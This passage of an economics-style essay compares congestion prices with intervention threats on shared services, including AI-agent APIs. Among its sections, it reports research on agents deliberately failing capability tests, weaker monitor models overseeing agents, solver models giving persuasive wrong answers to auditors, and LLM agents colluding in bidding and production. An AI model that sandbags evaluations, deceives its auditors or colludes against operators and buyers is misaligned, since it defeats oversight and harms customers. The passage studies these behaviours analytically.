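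### Enforcing a given target

Suppose the operator of the radio channel wants a user to transmit in 25% of slots. The proportional rule described earlier deters overuse if the device jams at least 4% of the user's acknowledgements for every percentage point of excess. That rate depends only on the target, so the same rule works whatever weight the user puts on throughput. It also works for a user whose payoff isn't logarithmic, as long as that user prefers more throughput to less. The right price, however, depends on that weight. At a price of $p$, a user with weight $\theta$ transmits with probability $\theta/p$, so to hold it to 25% the operator must charge 4 if its weight is 1 and 12 if its weight is 3.

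Intervention threatens to take away throughput, which is what the user wants. Pricing makes the user weigh throughput against money, so the operator has to know how much money throughput is worth to the user. In their paper on information revelation, Canzian and colleagues therefore list users' monetary valuations as something the operator must know for pricing but not for intervention.

The example of two agents sharing one API shows the same difference. Suppose their tasks are worth twice as much money as the operator thought. The gain from overuse and the loss from punishment both double, so the threat of punishment still holds each agent to 3 units. But a charge of 3 per unit is now too low, and each agent uses 3.5 units. The operator would have to charge 6 per unit to bring them back to 3 units each.

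Intervention requires the operator to know something about the agents if they differ in how they weigh throughput against delay. In Canzian and colleagues' model of a shared server, an agent's payoff is its use raised to a power $t$, multiplied by quality. A higher $t$ means the agent cares more about throughput. To hold two agents to 3 units each on the API, the operator has to add at least $2t - 1$ units of load per unit of excess, which is 1 unit when $t$ is 1 and 3 units when $t$ is 2. But an operator that knows only that $t$ is at most 2 can use the 3-unit rule for everyone, provided its device is powerful enough. With accurate monitoring, an unnecessarily strong threat does no harm, whereas too high a price reduces use too far.

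### Choosing the targets

Suppose two users share the channel, one with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of 3. Welfare is highest when the first transmits in 25% of slots and the second in 75%. A single price of 4 leads them to these choices, and the operator doesn't have to know which user is which. With intervention, the operator must set each user's target itself. The table counts payments as a transfer.

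| Scheme | User with weight 1 transmits | User with weight 3 transmits | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price of 4 for both | 25% | 75% | −4.5 |
| Correct individual targets | 25% | 75% | −4.5 |
| Equal targets | 50% | 50% | −5.5 |
| Correct targets, assigned to the wrong users | 75% | 25% | −8.9 |

An operator that can't tell the users apart would naturally set equal targets. These lower welfare as much as a 23% loss of throughput for both users would. To do better, the operator needs to know each user's weight, and a wrong guess can be much worse than equal targets. This explains why Canzian and colleagues, in their comparison on the radio channel, say that under both schemes the designer needs to know users' payoffs. But if payments count as lost, welfare under the price is −8.5, and equal targets are the better choice.

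The price of 4 is the sum of the two weights, which the operator may not know either. But it can find the price by watching how the users respond. At any price, their transmission probabilities add up to the sum of the weights divided by the price, and at the best price they add up to 100%. Suppose the operator tries a price of 5. The users transmit in 20% and 60% of slots, which add up to 80%, so the right price is 80% of 5, or 4. (With other payoff functions, the search would take more steps.)

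The response also reveals each user's weight. The operator could then remove the charge and set targets of 25% and 75%. A user that expected this would transmit more often while the charge lasted, to get a higher target later.

### Knowing the harm or knowing the right conduct

The legal scholar Robert Cooter made a similar distinction in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). He defined a price as a payment for doing something permitted, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden. Officials who can measure the harm but don't know how much of an activity is best should set a price. If they know what people should do but can't measure the harm from doing otherwise, they should set a standard and punish violations. The exact size matters less for a sanction than for a price, because most people comply with the standard as long as the sanction is large enough.

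With ordinary congestion on an API, the operator can calculate from its own queue how much delay a request adds for others, without knowing what the request is for. It has no good way of judging whether a research task deserves fifty searches or five hundred, so a price is easier to set than a limit enforced by sanctions. In other cases the sanction is easier to set. For example, an operator can be sure that no agent should retry a failed login a hundred times a second, even if it can't say how much each attempt harms other customers.

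### Setting a rule before demand is known

An operator may know the harm and the usual demand, but have to set its rule before it learns how much the agents need the service that day. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this problem in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), for a regulator that doesn't know firms' costs. On a shared service, the unknown is the value of requests. Suppose the value of one more request falls by $b$ for each extra unit of total use, and the harm it does to others rises by $h$. Requests may turn out to be worth more or less than expected, and the variance of this surprise is $\sigma^2$. If payments count as a transfer, the expected welfare advantage of a fixed price over a fixed limit is

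$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,(b - h)}{2b^2}.$$

Suppose requests are worth $u$ more than expected. Use stays the same under the limit, but under the price it rises by $u/b$, until the last request is again worth exactly the price. The ideal increase is $u/(b+h)$, which is smaller because each additional request does more harm than the one before. The limit therefore allows too little use and the price too much, and the price comes closer to the ideal if $h$ is less than $b$.

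For example, if $b$ is 1 and requests are worth 2 more than expected, use grows by 2 units under the price, however steeply harm rises. If harm rises gradually, with $h$ at 0.25, use should grow by 1.6, and welfare is 1.5 higher under the price than under the limit. If harm rises steeply, with $h$ at 4, use should grow by only 0.4, and welfare is 6 lower under the price.

A queue behaves in both ways, depending on how busy it is. For a server that needs one second per request, the formula used earlier gives the harm from one more request. Each extra percentage point of load raises that harm by 0.12 at 50% load and by 19 at 90%. In the busy hour described earlier, the operator expected requests to be worth 100 each, which made the best load 90%. The operator could reach that load with a charge of 90 or a limit on load. The table shows welfare per second if the operator's forecast of what requests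 are worth is slightly wrong.

| Actual value of a request | Fixed charge of 90 | Limit of 90% load | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 72.0 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| 100 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| 105 | 84.0 | 85.5 | 85.5 |

The limit works almost perfectly because the best load varies only from 89.7% to 90.2%. Under the fixed charge, the actual load ranges from 80% to 93%.

A charge that varied smoothly with the load would match the last column, and the operator could calculate it from the queue alone. So Weitzman's argument for limits applies when the price has to stay fixed for a while.

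Limits are also safer when harm is sudden or irreversible. When a shared pool of API credits is about to run out, for example, $h$ is enormous, and even brief overuse before the price adjusts could do serious harm.

With many agents, the advantage of a price depends on whether they all need more at the same time. Let $b$ now describe how quickly the value of requests falls for a single agent. If each of $N$ agents has its own independent surprise, the formula above gives the advantage of a price per agent. If the same surprise affects all of them, $Nh$ replaces $h$ in the numerator. With a hundred agents, $b$ at 1 and $h$ at 0.05, a price is better by $0.475\sigma^2$ per agent when surprises are independent and worse by $2\sigma^2$ per agent when they are shared. Independent surprises partly cancel out, and a price lets agents with urgent work use capacity that others don't need that day,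 which fixed individual limits don't allow. AI agents may often be closer to the shared case, for instance when a newly published software flaw sends thousands of coding agents to the same service within an hour.

### Sharing a fixed reward

An operator can also pay agents to avoid the busy hour. *Incentive Mechanisms for Internet Congestion Management* (Loiseau, Schwartz and colleagues) compares two ways of doing this. Under time-of-day pricing, the operator pays a fixed amount for each unit a user cuts from its peak demand. Under a fixed-budget rebate, the operator divides a fixed sum among users in proportion to their cuts. It can also run the rebate as a lottery in which a user's chance of winning equals its share of the total cut.

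Either scheme can achieve the best level of congestion if the operator knows demand. Suppose the operator expects a reward of 2 per unit to produce a cut of 50 units, but the agents turn out to be more flexible and cut 80. Time-of-day pricing then costs 160 instead of 100, and may move more work than is worthwhile. With a fixed budget of 100, the reward per unit falls as the cuts grow, so the agents stop somewhere between 50 and 80 units and the operator still pays 100.

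Loiseau and colleagues prove that the fixed budget is more robust to wrong information about demand if the harm from congestion rises steeply enough with load. The first cuts then bring most of the relief, so the reward should fall as the total cut grows. This resembles Weitzman's result because the fixed budget works partly like a price and partly like a limit.

Both schemes need a baseline for measuring each cut. In the model, every user has the same maximum peak demand, and the operator knows it. Real customers could open extra accounts to collect more rewards, as they could with refunds.

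### Asking the agents

The operator could also ask agents what they need, but the threat of intervention alone gives them no reason to answer honestly. Suppose the operator of the radio channel sets targets from the weights users report. If the user with weight 1 claims a weight of 3, both users get a target of 50%. The lying user's throughput rises fourfold, from 0.0625 to 0.25 packets per slot, and the operator never intervenes because the user keeps to its target. A bigger lie would raise its throughput further. If both users claim the highest weight the operator accepts, they get equal targets, as they would if the operator hadn't asked.

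Under a price of 4, a user would lose by exaggerating. If the user with weight 1 transmitted in 50% of slots instead of 25%, it would double its throughput, which is worth 0.69 to it, but pay 1 more.

Canzian and colleagues study what an operator can achieve by combining reports with threats. Each agent first reports its type, the power $t$ in its payoff, and the operator recommends a level of use. The agent then chooses its use, and the operator intervenes if the agent ignores the recommendation. An agent can therefore cheat by lying about its type, disobeying the recommendation, or both.

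The threat of intervention deters disobedience, but it can't deter an agent that lies about its type and then obeys, because that agent looks exactly like an honest agent of the type it claimed to be. Canzian and colleagues prove that the operator can get the best outcome only if a threat can make agents follow every recommendation without actual intervention, and if honesty is in each agent's interest even though the operator never intervenes.

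Whether an agent benefits from reporting its type honestly depends on how different the types are. Suppose two agents share the server that handles 12 requests per second, and the operator recommends the levels of use that maximise the product of their payoffs, which is the paper's measure of a fair and efficient outcome. One agent answers live customers and has a $t$ of 0.1, because it cares mostly about delay. The other processes documents overnight and has a $t$ of 1. If the live agent reports honestly, it gets 0.39 units of use at a quality of 7.7, for a payoff of 7.0. If it claims to be an overnight agent, it gets 3 units at a quality of 6, and its payoff falls to 6.7 because it gains little from the extra capacity and dislikes the extra delay.

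Suppose the possible types are 1 and 2, and both agents have $t = 1$. If the first agent is honest, it uses 3 units and gets 18, as in the running example. If it claims to be type 2, the operator recommends 4.8 units. Quality drops to 4.8, but the agent's payoff rises to 23, so the operator can't get the best outcome here.

Canzian and colleagues prove that the operator can't reach the best outcome when the possible types of agent are close enough together. At that outcome, at least one type wants to use a little more than the operator recommends, so it gains by claiming to be a slightly higher type. If types can take any value in a range, the best outcome is never possible.

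Canzian and colleagues propose two alternatives. In one, the operator raises the recommended use for agents that are tempted to lie until they no longer gain by lying. In the other, it ignores reports and recommends the same use to everyone, based on how common each type is. They tested both with users equally likely to be type 0.1 or type 1. The first did better with fewer than eight users and the second with eight or more, because the mix of types is more predictable in a large group. (They say that full efficiency is possible with up to three users, but their formulas imply that lying is slightly better than honesty at three, so the limit seems to be two.) On an API with thousands of agents, reports with no price attached may therefore add little to what the operator already knows from past traffic.

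### Agents that can hide what they can do

An AI agent may also conceal its abilities. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a designer who doesn't know an agent's goals, abilities or information. The theory assumes that the agent has stable goals. Its central assumption is that an agent can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one beyond its abilities.

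In most of their examples, the right action is a number between 0 and 1. Every value is equally likely, and only the agent learns the right one. The designer's loss is the square of the agent's error. The agent aims too high by a fixed amount, called its bias. On a shared service, the right action could stand for how much use the current task justifies, and the bias for how much more the agent would like. The model doesn't include congestion, so the bias takes the place of the externality.

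Suppose the designer knows that the bias is 0.25. With no limit or charge, the loss is 0.0625. If the designer restricts the agent to a set of permitted actions, the best set has a single upper limit of 0.75, which reduces the loss to 0.042. The agent still uses too much when the right amount is well below the limit, and it can't use enough when the right amount is close to 1. A charge of 0.5 per unit reduces the loss to zero, because it cancels the bias exactly and still lets the agent use what it knows about the task.

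If the designer doesn't know the bias, it might offer a choice of permission sets and hope that different agents pick different ones. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when every agent can claim any bias, and the possible biases aren't too large, the best single limit does at least as well as any such menu. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, for example, the best limit is 0.71 and the average loss is 0.047. The model's formulas also imply that a charge of 0.5 does better, with an average loss of 0.0225, even though that charge is right only for the average bias of 0.25. This fits Weitzman's result, since the loss in this model grows gradually.

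Testing agents' ability can help the operator set better limits, but only if more capable agents get looser ones. If the operator gives a low limit to any agent that proves it can run a thousand requests in parallel, agents with that ability have a reason to fail the test, and the operator will seldom identify them. If more capable agents are also less biased, they should get looser limits anyway, so testing works as well as knowing each agent's ability and bias. If they are more biased, testing doesn't help, and the operator can do no better than setting one limit for everyone. Both results assume that the operator knows how bias varies with ability and sets only upper limits.

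### Letting a monitor choose the instrument

A designer can also leave the decision to a weaker AI model that monitors the agent, for example by reading its reasoning. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the monitor learns the agent's bias exactly but not the right action, and it has a bias of its own. They compare three powers the designer could give the monitor. The first lets it approve the agent or replace it with a fixed action of 0.5. The second lets it choose the agent's permitted actions, and the third lets it choose a reward for each action, which can work like a charge. The table uses their formulas to show the designer's loss when the monitor's bias is 0.1.

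| What the monitor controls | Loss if the agent is unbiased | Loss if the agent's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or rejection | 0 | 0.090 |
| Permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that controls rewards steers every agent to the action the monitor prefers, so the monitor's bias always hurts the designer. Giving the monitor this control is still worthwhile if biased agents are common. With these numbers, approval is best if fewer than about 9% of agents are biased, permitted actions are best between 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above 12%.

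Bergemann and colleagues then construct a menu of rewards from which even a biased monitor picks the one that leads the agent to the right action. The designer needs to know only an upper bound on the monitor's bias. Each reward cancels one level of agent bias, but also makes two extreme actions attractive if the monitor picks the wrong reward. Suppose the monitor would like a little overuse and picks the reward meant for a less biased agent. Whenever the right action is close to 1, the agent will then jump to an extreme action that the monitor dislikes far more than the right one.

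This requires a monitor that measures the agent's bias without error, an agent that always chooses its best action, and a designer willing to leave the extreme actions available. If the monitor underestimates the bias by 0.05 and the upper extreme is 1.8, as in one of the paper's illustrations, the agent jumps to the extreme 5% of the time. The average loss is 0.036, about 15 times the loss from the same error under an ordinary linear charge. On a live service, the extreme action would be a flood of requests.

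### When rewards cost nothing

If the designer controls an agent's training, it can reward the agent with points, which cost nothing and have no upper limit. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, with such rewards, a designer with at least two agents can get honest reports and achieve any outcome the agents can carry out. The method scores each agent's report by how well it predicts the others' reports.

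In one example, each of two agents has a private type, high or low. A low agent knows that the other is high, and a high agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other is high. The designer knows these beliefs, so it can treat each report as a forecast of the other agent's report and score the forecast's accuracy. A high agent scores 5/9 on average for the truth and 3/9 for a lie, while a low agent scores 1 for the truth and 7/9 for a lie. Both types therefore average 2/9 of a point more by telling the truth. If an agent could gain 1,000 by lying, the designer would have to multiply the scores by at least 4,500.

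The result assumes a finite number of types, each with different beliefs about the other agents. The designer must know those beliefs and be able to rule out any action it doesn't want. The proof shows only that honesty is one possible equilibrium, so agents that coordinate their reports might reach another.

In a second result, the designer can bring two agents arbitrarily close to the right action by tying each agent's reward to the difference between their actions. This works only if the agents' biases point in opposite directions and the designer knows exactly how one bias depends on the other. The result doesn't cover agents that crowd an API, because they are all biased toward using too much.

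An operator can reward its customers' agents only with money or better service, and both are costly and limited. If an agent could gain $1,000 by lying, its scores would vary by thousands of dollars depending on what the other agent reported.

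## Will the operator carry out the threat?

The threats described so far do not reduce welfare, because agents believe them and comply, so the operator never has to carry them out. Suppose one of the two agents on the API doubts the threat and raises its use from 3 to 4.5, which lowers welfare from 36 to 33.75. The operator had threatened to respond by adding about half a unit of useless load. Doing so would lower welfare by another 3.9 and undo none of the harm, because the agent has already chosen its level of use. An operator that cares only about welfare and decides case by case would therefore do nothing. If both agents foresee this, each uses 4, as it would with no rule.

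A commercial operator has further reasons to hesitate. The agent may be halfway through a job, so cutting it off wastes the computing it has already used, and its owner may switch to another service. Park and van der Schaar avoid this problem by assuming that the manager can commit to its rule. They see it as an advantage that intervention doesn't require repeated dealings or patient users. But if the operator can't commit, the operator has to be patient instead of the users.

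A price is more credible than a threat to intervene, because the operator gains by collecting the charge once an agent has used the service. However, the operator may not keep the price as low as the Pigouvian level.

### When watching costs money

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking a rule as a calculation. As Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, an offender weighs the gain from misconduct against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. In the two-agent example, overuse gains an agent 2.25. A penalty of 2.25 that is sure to be imposed cancels that gain, and so does a 10% chance of losing 22.5. If each check costs money, the operator would rather check rarely and punish heavily.

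Counting requests costs an API operator almost nothing, but investigating a suspicious case takes staff time or a second AI model. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2024) point out in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* that models in Becker's tradition usually assume the enforcer can commit to its rate of checking.

Agarwal and colleagues study what happens when the checker responds to incentives too. In their game, one language model, the solver, can answer properly or give a persuasive wrong answer, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for a thorough check. The game also describes an agent that can keep to a limit or exceed it and an operator that can audit the agent or not.

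The game between the operator and the agents has no equilibrium in which everyone acts predictably. If agents always comply, audits waste money, so the operator stops auditing. Agents then overuse the service, which makes audits worthwhile again, so the operator resumes them and agents go back to complying. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options.

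Let $q$ be the chance of an audit, $g$ the agent's gain from overuse and $F$ what it loses if an audit catches it. The agent is indifferent when $qF = g$. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent complies. The operator gains $R$ from catching an overuser, pays $c$ for every audit and loses a further $f$ if the agent turns out to have complied. On average an audit brings it

$$(1-p)R - pf - c,$$

which is zero at the equilibrium. The two probabilities are therefore

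$$q = \frac{g}{F}, \qquad p = \frac{R - c}{R + f}.$$

The penalty $F$ doesn't appear in the formula for compliance. The table first shows the result for a catch reward of 1, an audit cost of 0.2, a false-alarm cost of 0.6 and a penalty four times the gain from overuse. It then shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| | Chance of an audit | Agents that comply |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | 50% |
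| Penalty doubled | 12.5% | 50% |
| Catch reward doubled | 25% | 69% |
| Audit cost halved | 25% | 56% |
| No cost for false alarms | 25% | 80% |

If the penalty doubles, the operator audits half as often and agents comply no more than before. The operator cuts back on auditing until agents are again indifferent between complying and violating. To raise compliance, the operator has to increase its own incentive to audit.

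### What commitment is worth

Commitment removes this problem. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that an inspector that can commit to the same inspection rate gets full compliance, provided the inspector prefers compliance to violations at that rate. At exactly 25% the agent is indifferent between complying and violating, but at a slightly higher rate it would strictly prefer to comply, so in equilibrium it complies.

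Suppose the catch reward of 1 is the harm that a successful audit prevents. Without commitment, the operator loses 0.5 per agent on average, through unnoticed overuse and the cost of audits. If it commits to auditing a quarter of the time, every agent complies and it loses only the cost of the audits, which is 0.2. Becker's advice to punish more heavily helps only if the operator commits to auditing. Doubling the penalty then halves the loss to 0.1, whereas without commitment the loss stays at 0.5.

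Agents must be able to believe the announced inspection rate. Von Stengel imagines using a roulette wheel to decide whether an inspection takes place, so that anyone can verify the probability. An API operator could use software to make the random draw and have an outside auditor check the software.

Von Stengel mainly studies an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, facing an inspectee who can count the inspections. Suppose there is one inspection for two periods, and the inspectee loses as much from getting caught as it gains from an undetected violation. The inspector should then inspect in the first period with probability one-third. With commitment, the inspectee complies while an inspection remains and violates once it has been used. An operator that audits each account exactly once a month has the same weakness, because a customer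 audited on the third knows it will not be audited again until the next month.

### Rewards that keep adapting

Agarwal and colleagues want agents to comply while the auditor rarely has to act. That outcome isn't an equilibrium under fixed rewards, and models that learn by trial and error don't reliably settle at the mixed equilibrium either, so the researchers keep changing the rewards. The solver and the auditor train under one set of rewards for a while, then an outer program measures how well the pair is doing and picks the next set from a list of eight. This relies on models changing their behaviour gradually, so that the program can adjust the rewards before the pair drifts away from the desired outcome.

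One experiment tested the idea on the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The solver either wrote code for a problem or abstained, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or let the code pass. With adaptive rewards, the share of all samples that were wrong solutions fell from 62% to 29% over 80 rounds. With fixed rewards it stayed at about 60%, so adaptive rewards cut wrong solutions by up to 52%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming tasks, the rate was 57%, compared with 84% for a model trained on a simple fixed reward. But the adaptively trained model also abstained much more and solved fewer tasks overall. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

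The experiment concerns training and involves no shared resource. An operator would find the method hard to copy because its customers can read a new rule and respond the same day. An operator that keeps revising its penalties also loses the main benefit of announcing them, which is that agents know what to expect.

### What can bind an operator

The most obvious way to make the threat credible is to automate it. *Repeated Games With Intervention* (Xiao, Park and van der Schaar, 2011) treats the intervention device as a machine that has no objective of its own and does what its designer programmed. A rate limiter of this kind acts even when the operator could lose a customer as a result. But the people who run it do worry about losing customers, and they can change the program or exempt a large account. In the running example, the other agent loses 4.5 when an exempt agent overuses the service.

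Favours undermine a price in much the same way. If one agent negotiates its charge down from 3 to 1 per unit, it uses 4.3 units, and the other agent, still paying 3, cuts back to 2.3. Total welfare, counting payments as transfers, hardly changes, at 35.6, but the payoff of the agent without the discount falls from 9 to 5.4.

A contract can give the operator a reason to enforce its own rule. Suppose the contract says that if the operator fails to restrict an overuser, it must pay the other customer 4.5, the amount that customer loses from the overuse. The operator will then enforce the limit unless keeping the overuser happy is worth more than 4.5 to it. The injured customer needs a way to prove that enforcement failed, such as an outside auditor with access to the logs.

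Reputation can also make a threat believable, if the threat is mild enough. Suppose the operator cares about welfare, and that if it lets one case of overuse pass, agents never believe it again. Welfare is then 32 in every later period instead of 36. Let $\delta$ be the weight the operator gives to the next period relative to the present one. Enforcing the rule pays if its immediate cost is at most

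$$\frac{4\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

The table applies this to three penalties for an agent that has raised its use to 4.5.

| Penalty | Welfare lost by carrying it out | Smallest $\delta$ that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Take a ninth of the overuser's benefit | 2.25 | 0.36 |
| Add 0.51 units of useless load | 3.9 | 0.49 |
| Shut down the service | 33.75 | 0.89 |

An operator that cannot commit to its threat in advance would shut everything down only if it valued the future almost as much as the present. A less destructive threat is easier to believe.

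Reputation works only if customers can see what the operator does, and they seldom learn how a service treated somebody else's agent. Che and colleagues describe a motive that doesn't depend on customers seeing anything. In their model, opportunities for violations come and go unseen, as when a new way of exploiting a system starts to circulate, and the monitor learns about them only by catching someone. A short-sighted monitor checks only when the expected harm justifies the cost. In their main illustration, full monitoring costs 1.5 per unit of time, and violations would do 2 in harm if agents took every opportunity. A short-sighted monitor that ignores past data therefore finds checking worthwhile only if agents take at least three-quarters of their opportunities, so agents take at least that share, whatever the penalty.

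A monitor that also values the information it gets from checking will check more often than the current risk justifies. This in effect commits it to keep checking, so agents who know this violate less, and a heavier penalty deters them again. The advantage disappears if agents can see the same detection records, because they can then work out when the monitor estimates that the risk is low. An operator that wants a reputation for enforcement might therefore publish totals after a delay and keep its latest detections private.

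### Losing future access

An operator that deals with the same customers repeatedly can also penalise overuse by withholding access later. In the two-agent example, an agent gains 2.25 from overuse but loses 18 if it is suspended in the next period. The threat of suspension therefore deters any agent with at least a one-in-eight chance of needing the service again.

Suspending an agent also does the operator little harm. If it suspends one of the two agents and lets the other use 6 units, welfare stays at 36. On a crowded service, other customers can take up the freed capacity, so the operator loses least from a suspension when overuse does the most harm. On a quiet service, the operator loses the suspended customer's business.

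The threat of losing future access deters agents less when a hundred share the service. Each agent gets only 0.36 per period from complying, but could gain 8.8 by overusing the service once. Even a permanent ban, with no other penalty, deters only agents with at least a 96% chance of needing the service again in each following period.

Xiao and colleagues analyse repeated interactions in which users help punish one another. In one example, four users share a server that handles 10 units of traffic, and each can send at most 2.5. If one user breaks the agreed pattern, the others retaliate by sending as much as they can. This threat is also hard to believe, because a user does better by sending less than its maximum when the other three send 2.5 each. If the intervention device adds 2.5 units of its own, the service becomes worthless even if one user sends nothing. No user then gains by holding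 back, so the retaliation can continue indefinitely.

The device also lets the scheme work with less patient users. For one target in that example, users must weight the next period's payoff at least 0.96 times as much as the current one's without intervention, and 0.91 times with it. If the weight instead represents the chance that a user stays for another period, the average stay required falls from 25 periods to about 11. Users take turns sending, which suits them because their payoff rises more than proportionally with throughput. Their combined payoff is 96, compared with 64 under the best one-off incentive scheme that gives each user the same minimum payoff.

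These results assume that everyone observes everyone else's actions accurately, which doesn't hold for anonymous agents on an API. They also assume that users expect to return. An AI agent created for a single task won't use the service again, so the penalty has to fall on the customer who sent it.

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, builds future access into a general theory of controlling AI agents. Tian separates what an agent is able to do from what the designer authorises it to do, such as calling a tool or using more computing power. Because behaviour today affects authorisation tomorrow, future access can reward or discipline present conduct. An agent stays at the recommended action if the marginal benefit of moving away from it equals the marginal cost, counting both today's rewards and future ones. For an agent tempted to overuse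 a service, the condition becomes

$$\text{gain from one more unit} = \text{charge today} + \delta \times \text{loss of future benefit}.$$

In the running example, an agent at the target gains 3 from one more unit. If that unit also reduces the agent's benefit from access in the next period by 2, and the agent gives that period half the weight of the present, the future loss offsets 1 of the 3. A charge of 2 offsets the rest. In one of Tian's applications, the designer can offer only limited rewards for good conduct, so the designer does best to give the agent less control from the start.

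Tian's designer still commits to the whole scheme at the start. In practice, an operator with spare capacity to sell may want to lift a customer's suspension immediately, and customers who expect this have less reason to comply.

### The operator's own interest

An operator may set the price to maximize revenue instead of welfare. At a charge of $p$ per unit, the two agents use $(12-p)/3$ each, so revenue is $2p(12-p)/3$. Revenue peaks at a price of 6, twice the Pigouvian price. The operator then earns 24 instead of 18, and each agent keeps 4 instead of 9. Even if payments are counted as transfers rather than losses, welfare at this price is no higher than with no charge.

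The temptation to charge more than the Pigouvian price shrinks as the number of agents grows. Revenue still peaks at a price of 6, but with a hundred agents the Pigouvian price is 5.94. With so many agents competing for the service, they keep almost none of its value after paying. The operator collects the rest, so it wants that value to be as large as possible. MacKie-Mason and Varian found that this holds when customers are alike, but not always when they differ.

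Even an operator that charges exactly the Pigouvian price can profit from congestion. Suppose that customers in the earlier queue, where each request is worth 100, never want to send more than one request per second. With a server that handles one per second, the Pigouvian price is 90 and the operator collects 81 per second. If the operator doubles the server's speed, it can serve every request and welfare rises from 81 to 99, but the price and the operator's revenue both fall to 1. An operator that depends on congestion charges would therefore rather not buy the faster server.

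Intervention creates a different conflict when the operator also earns money from use. Suppose the operator earns 0.5 per unit. If it doesn't intervene, the two agents use 3.83 units each and it earns 3.83. If it holds them to 3 units each, it earns 3. Unless poor service drives customers away, the operator earns more by ignoring the overuse.

Fines can also make overuse profitable for the operator. In the audit example, suppose the operator keeps the catch reward of 1 as a fine and doesn't mind the harm to other customers. If it committed to auditing a quarter of the time, everyone would comply and it would lose 0.2 per agent. Auditing slightly less often would lead every agent to overuse the service and earn the operator almost 0.2 from each. Von Stengel's result doesn't help here, because this operator prefers violations.

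A seller can also throttle customers to sell them upgrades. Suppose the operator limits the two agents to 2 units each and offers to raise the limit to 3 for an extra 3.9. If neither upgrades, each gets a benefit of 16. If only one upgrades, its benefit rises to 21 and the other's falls to 14. If both do, each gets 18. The upgrade is therefore worth 5 to an agent if its rival hasn't upgraded and 4 if its rival has, so both buy it. After paying, each is left with 14.1, less than if neither had upgraded, and the operator earns 7.8. Total welfare is 36, the best possible, because both agents now use 3 units, so almost all of the conflict is over how that welfare is divided.

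Changing how the operator gets paid removes some of these motives and creates others. An operator that must return all congestion revenue to its customers has no reason to overcharge. An operator funded by flat subscriptions has no reason to tolerate overuse, but it gains by setting limits lower than is best for welfare, because every request costs it money.

Customers can partly check whether a charge or limit is meant to control congestion. When the service is nearly idle, a Pigouvian price falls close to zero, and a limit meant to prevent congestion shouldn't restrict anyone. If the charge stays high or the throttling continues when the service is quiet, the operator is probably covering its costs or selling something.

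## Do AI agents respond to prices and threats as the theory assumes?

The theory assumes that each agent knows the rule, weighs what it gains from extra use against what it would lose under the rule, and acts alone. A price or a threat keeps the two agents in the running example to 3 units each only if these assumptions are true. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language-model agents met each requirement in some settings and failed it in others, and the wording of the prompt often affected whether they met it.

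### Bidding for a shared service

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents bid for shares of a fixed capacity. Each agent pays its bid and gets capacity in proportion to it. For example, if one agent bids 1 and the others bid 3 in total, it pays 1 and gets a quarter of the capacity. The bids set the price per unit, rather than the operator. The price equals the sum of the bids divided by the capacity, so it rises when agents bid more.

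If every agent takes this price as given, the agents that value the capacity most get it. But a large bidder may notice that its own bid raises the price, and bid too little. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that selfish bidding preserves at least three-quarters of the best possible value, counting payments as transfers. In the worst case, one agent values the whole capacity at 1 and many small agents value it at half as much. The total value would be 1 if the first agent got everything. In equilibrium it buys only half, because a higher bid would raise the price of all it buys. The total value is then 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

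The main experiments used two agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Suppose each agent values the whole capacity at 2. Selfish agents each bid 0.5, get half the capacity, and have 0.5 left after paying. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but have 0.9 left.

The agents played selfishly when the prompt told them to consider only the current round. They cooperated when the prompt gave a ten-round horizon, explained how lower bids would save both agents money, suggested signalling with a low bid, and told them to punish an opponent that took advantage. In three trials with such a prompt, bids fell until the agents' payoffs were close to the highest possible. When the prompt gave a longer horizon but no such advice, the agents changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on how they started.

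Yao and colleagues count this as a gain in welfare because they treat bids as lost. If bids are instead a transfer to the operator, the cooperation did not raise total welfare, and an operator would call it bid rigging. The agents split the capacity as before, and the operator collected less (0.2 instead of 1 if both bid 0.1).

Their second game is the running example with 15 in place of 12. Selfish agents use 5 each and get 25 each, while the best arrangement is 3.75 each, which gives them about 28 each. In one ten-round game, the agents reached 3.75 by the fifth round without any charge or threat from an operator. When the researchers made one agent overuse the resource, the other raised its own use, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut back. This restraint weakened towards the end, when one agent raised its use to 4.5 in the ninth round and played its best reply in the last. In larger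 groups, agents cooperated only if they could see what each of the others did. They behaved erratically when they saw only the total, which may be the most that customers of an API could see.

The comparison between the two remedies changes when agents already hold back voluntarily. A threat does them no harm because they never cross the limit, but a Pigouvian price makes them cut their use further. Two cooperating agents who face a charge of 3 per unit would cut their total use to 4.5 instead of 6, as would a single customer who owns both.

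### Knowing the rule

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether stating a rule is enough to prevent collusion. Two language-model firms repeatedly chose how much to produce of two goods, and could raise their profits at the buyers' expense by each leaving one good to the other. Some pairs faced no rule, some had a ban on collusion in their prompts, and some faced a published scheme of warnings, fines and suspensions. The fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matched and mixed pairs, and ran each condition 90 times.

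| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 79,829 |
| Ban in the prompt | 44% | 76,711 |
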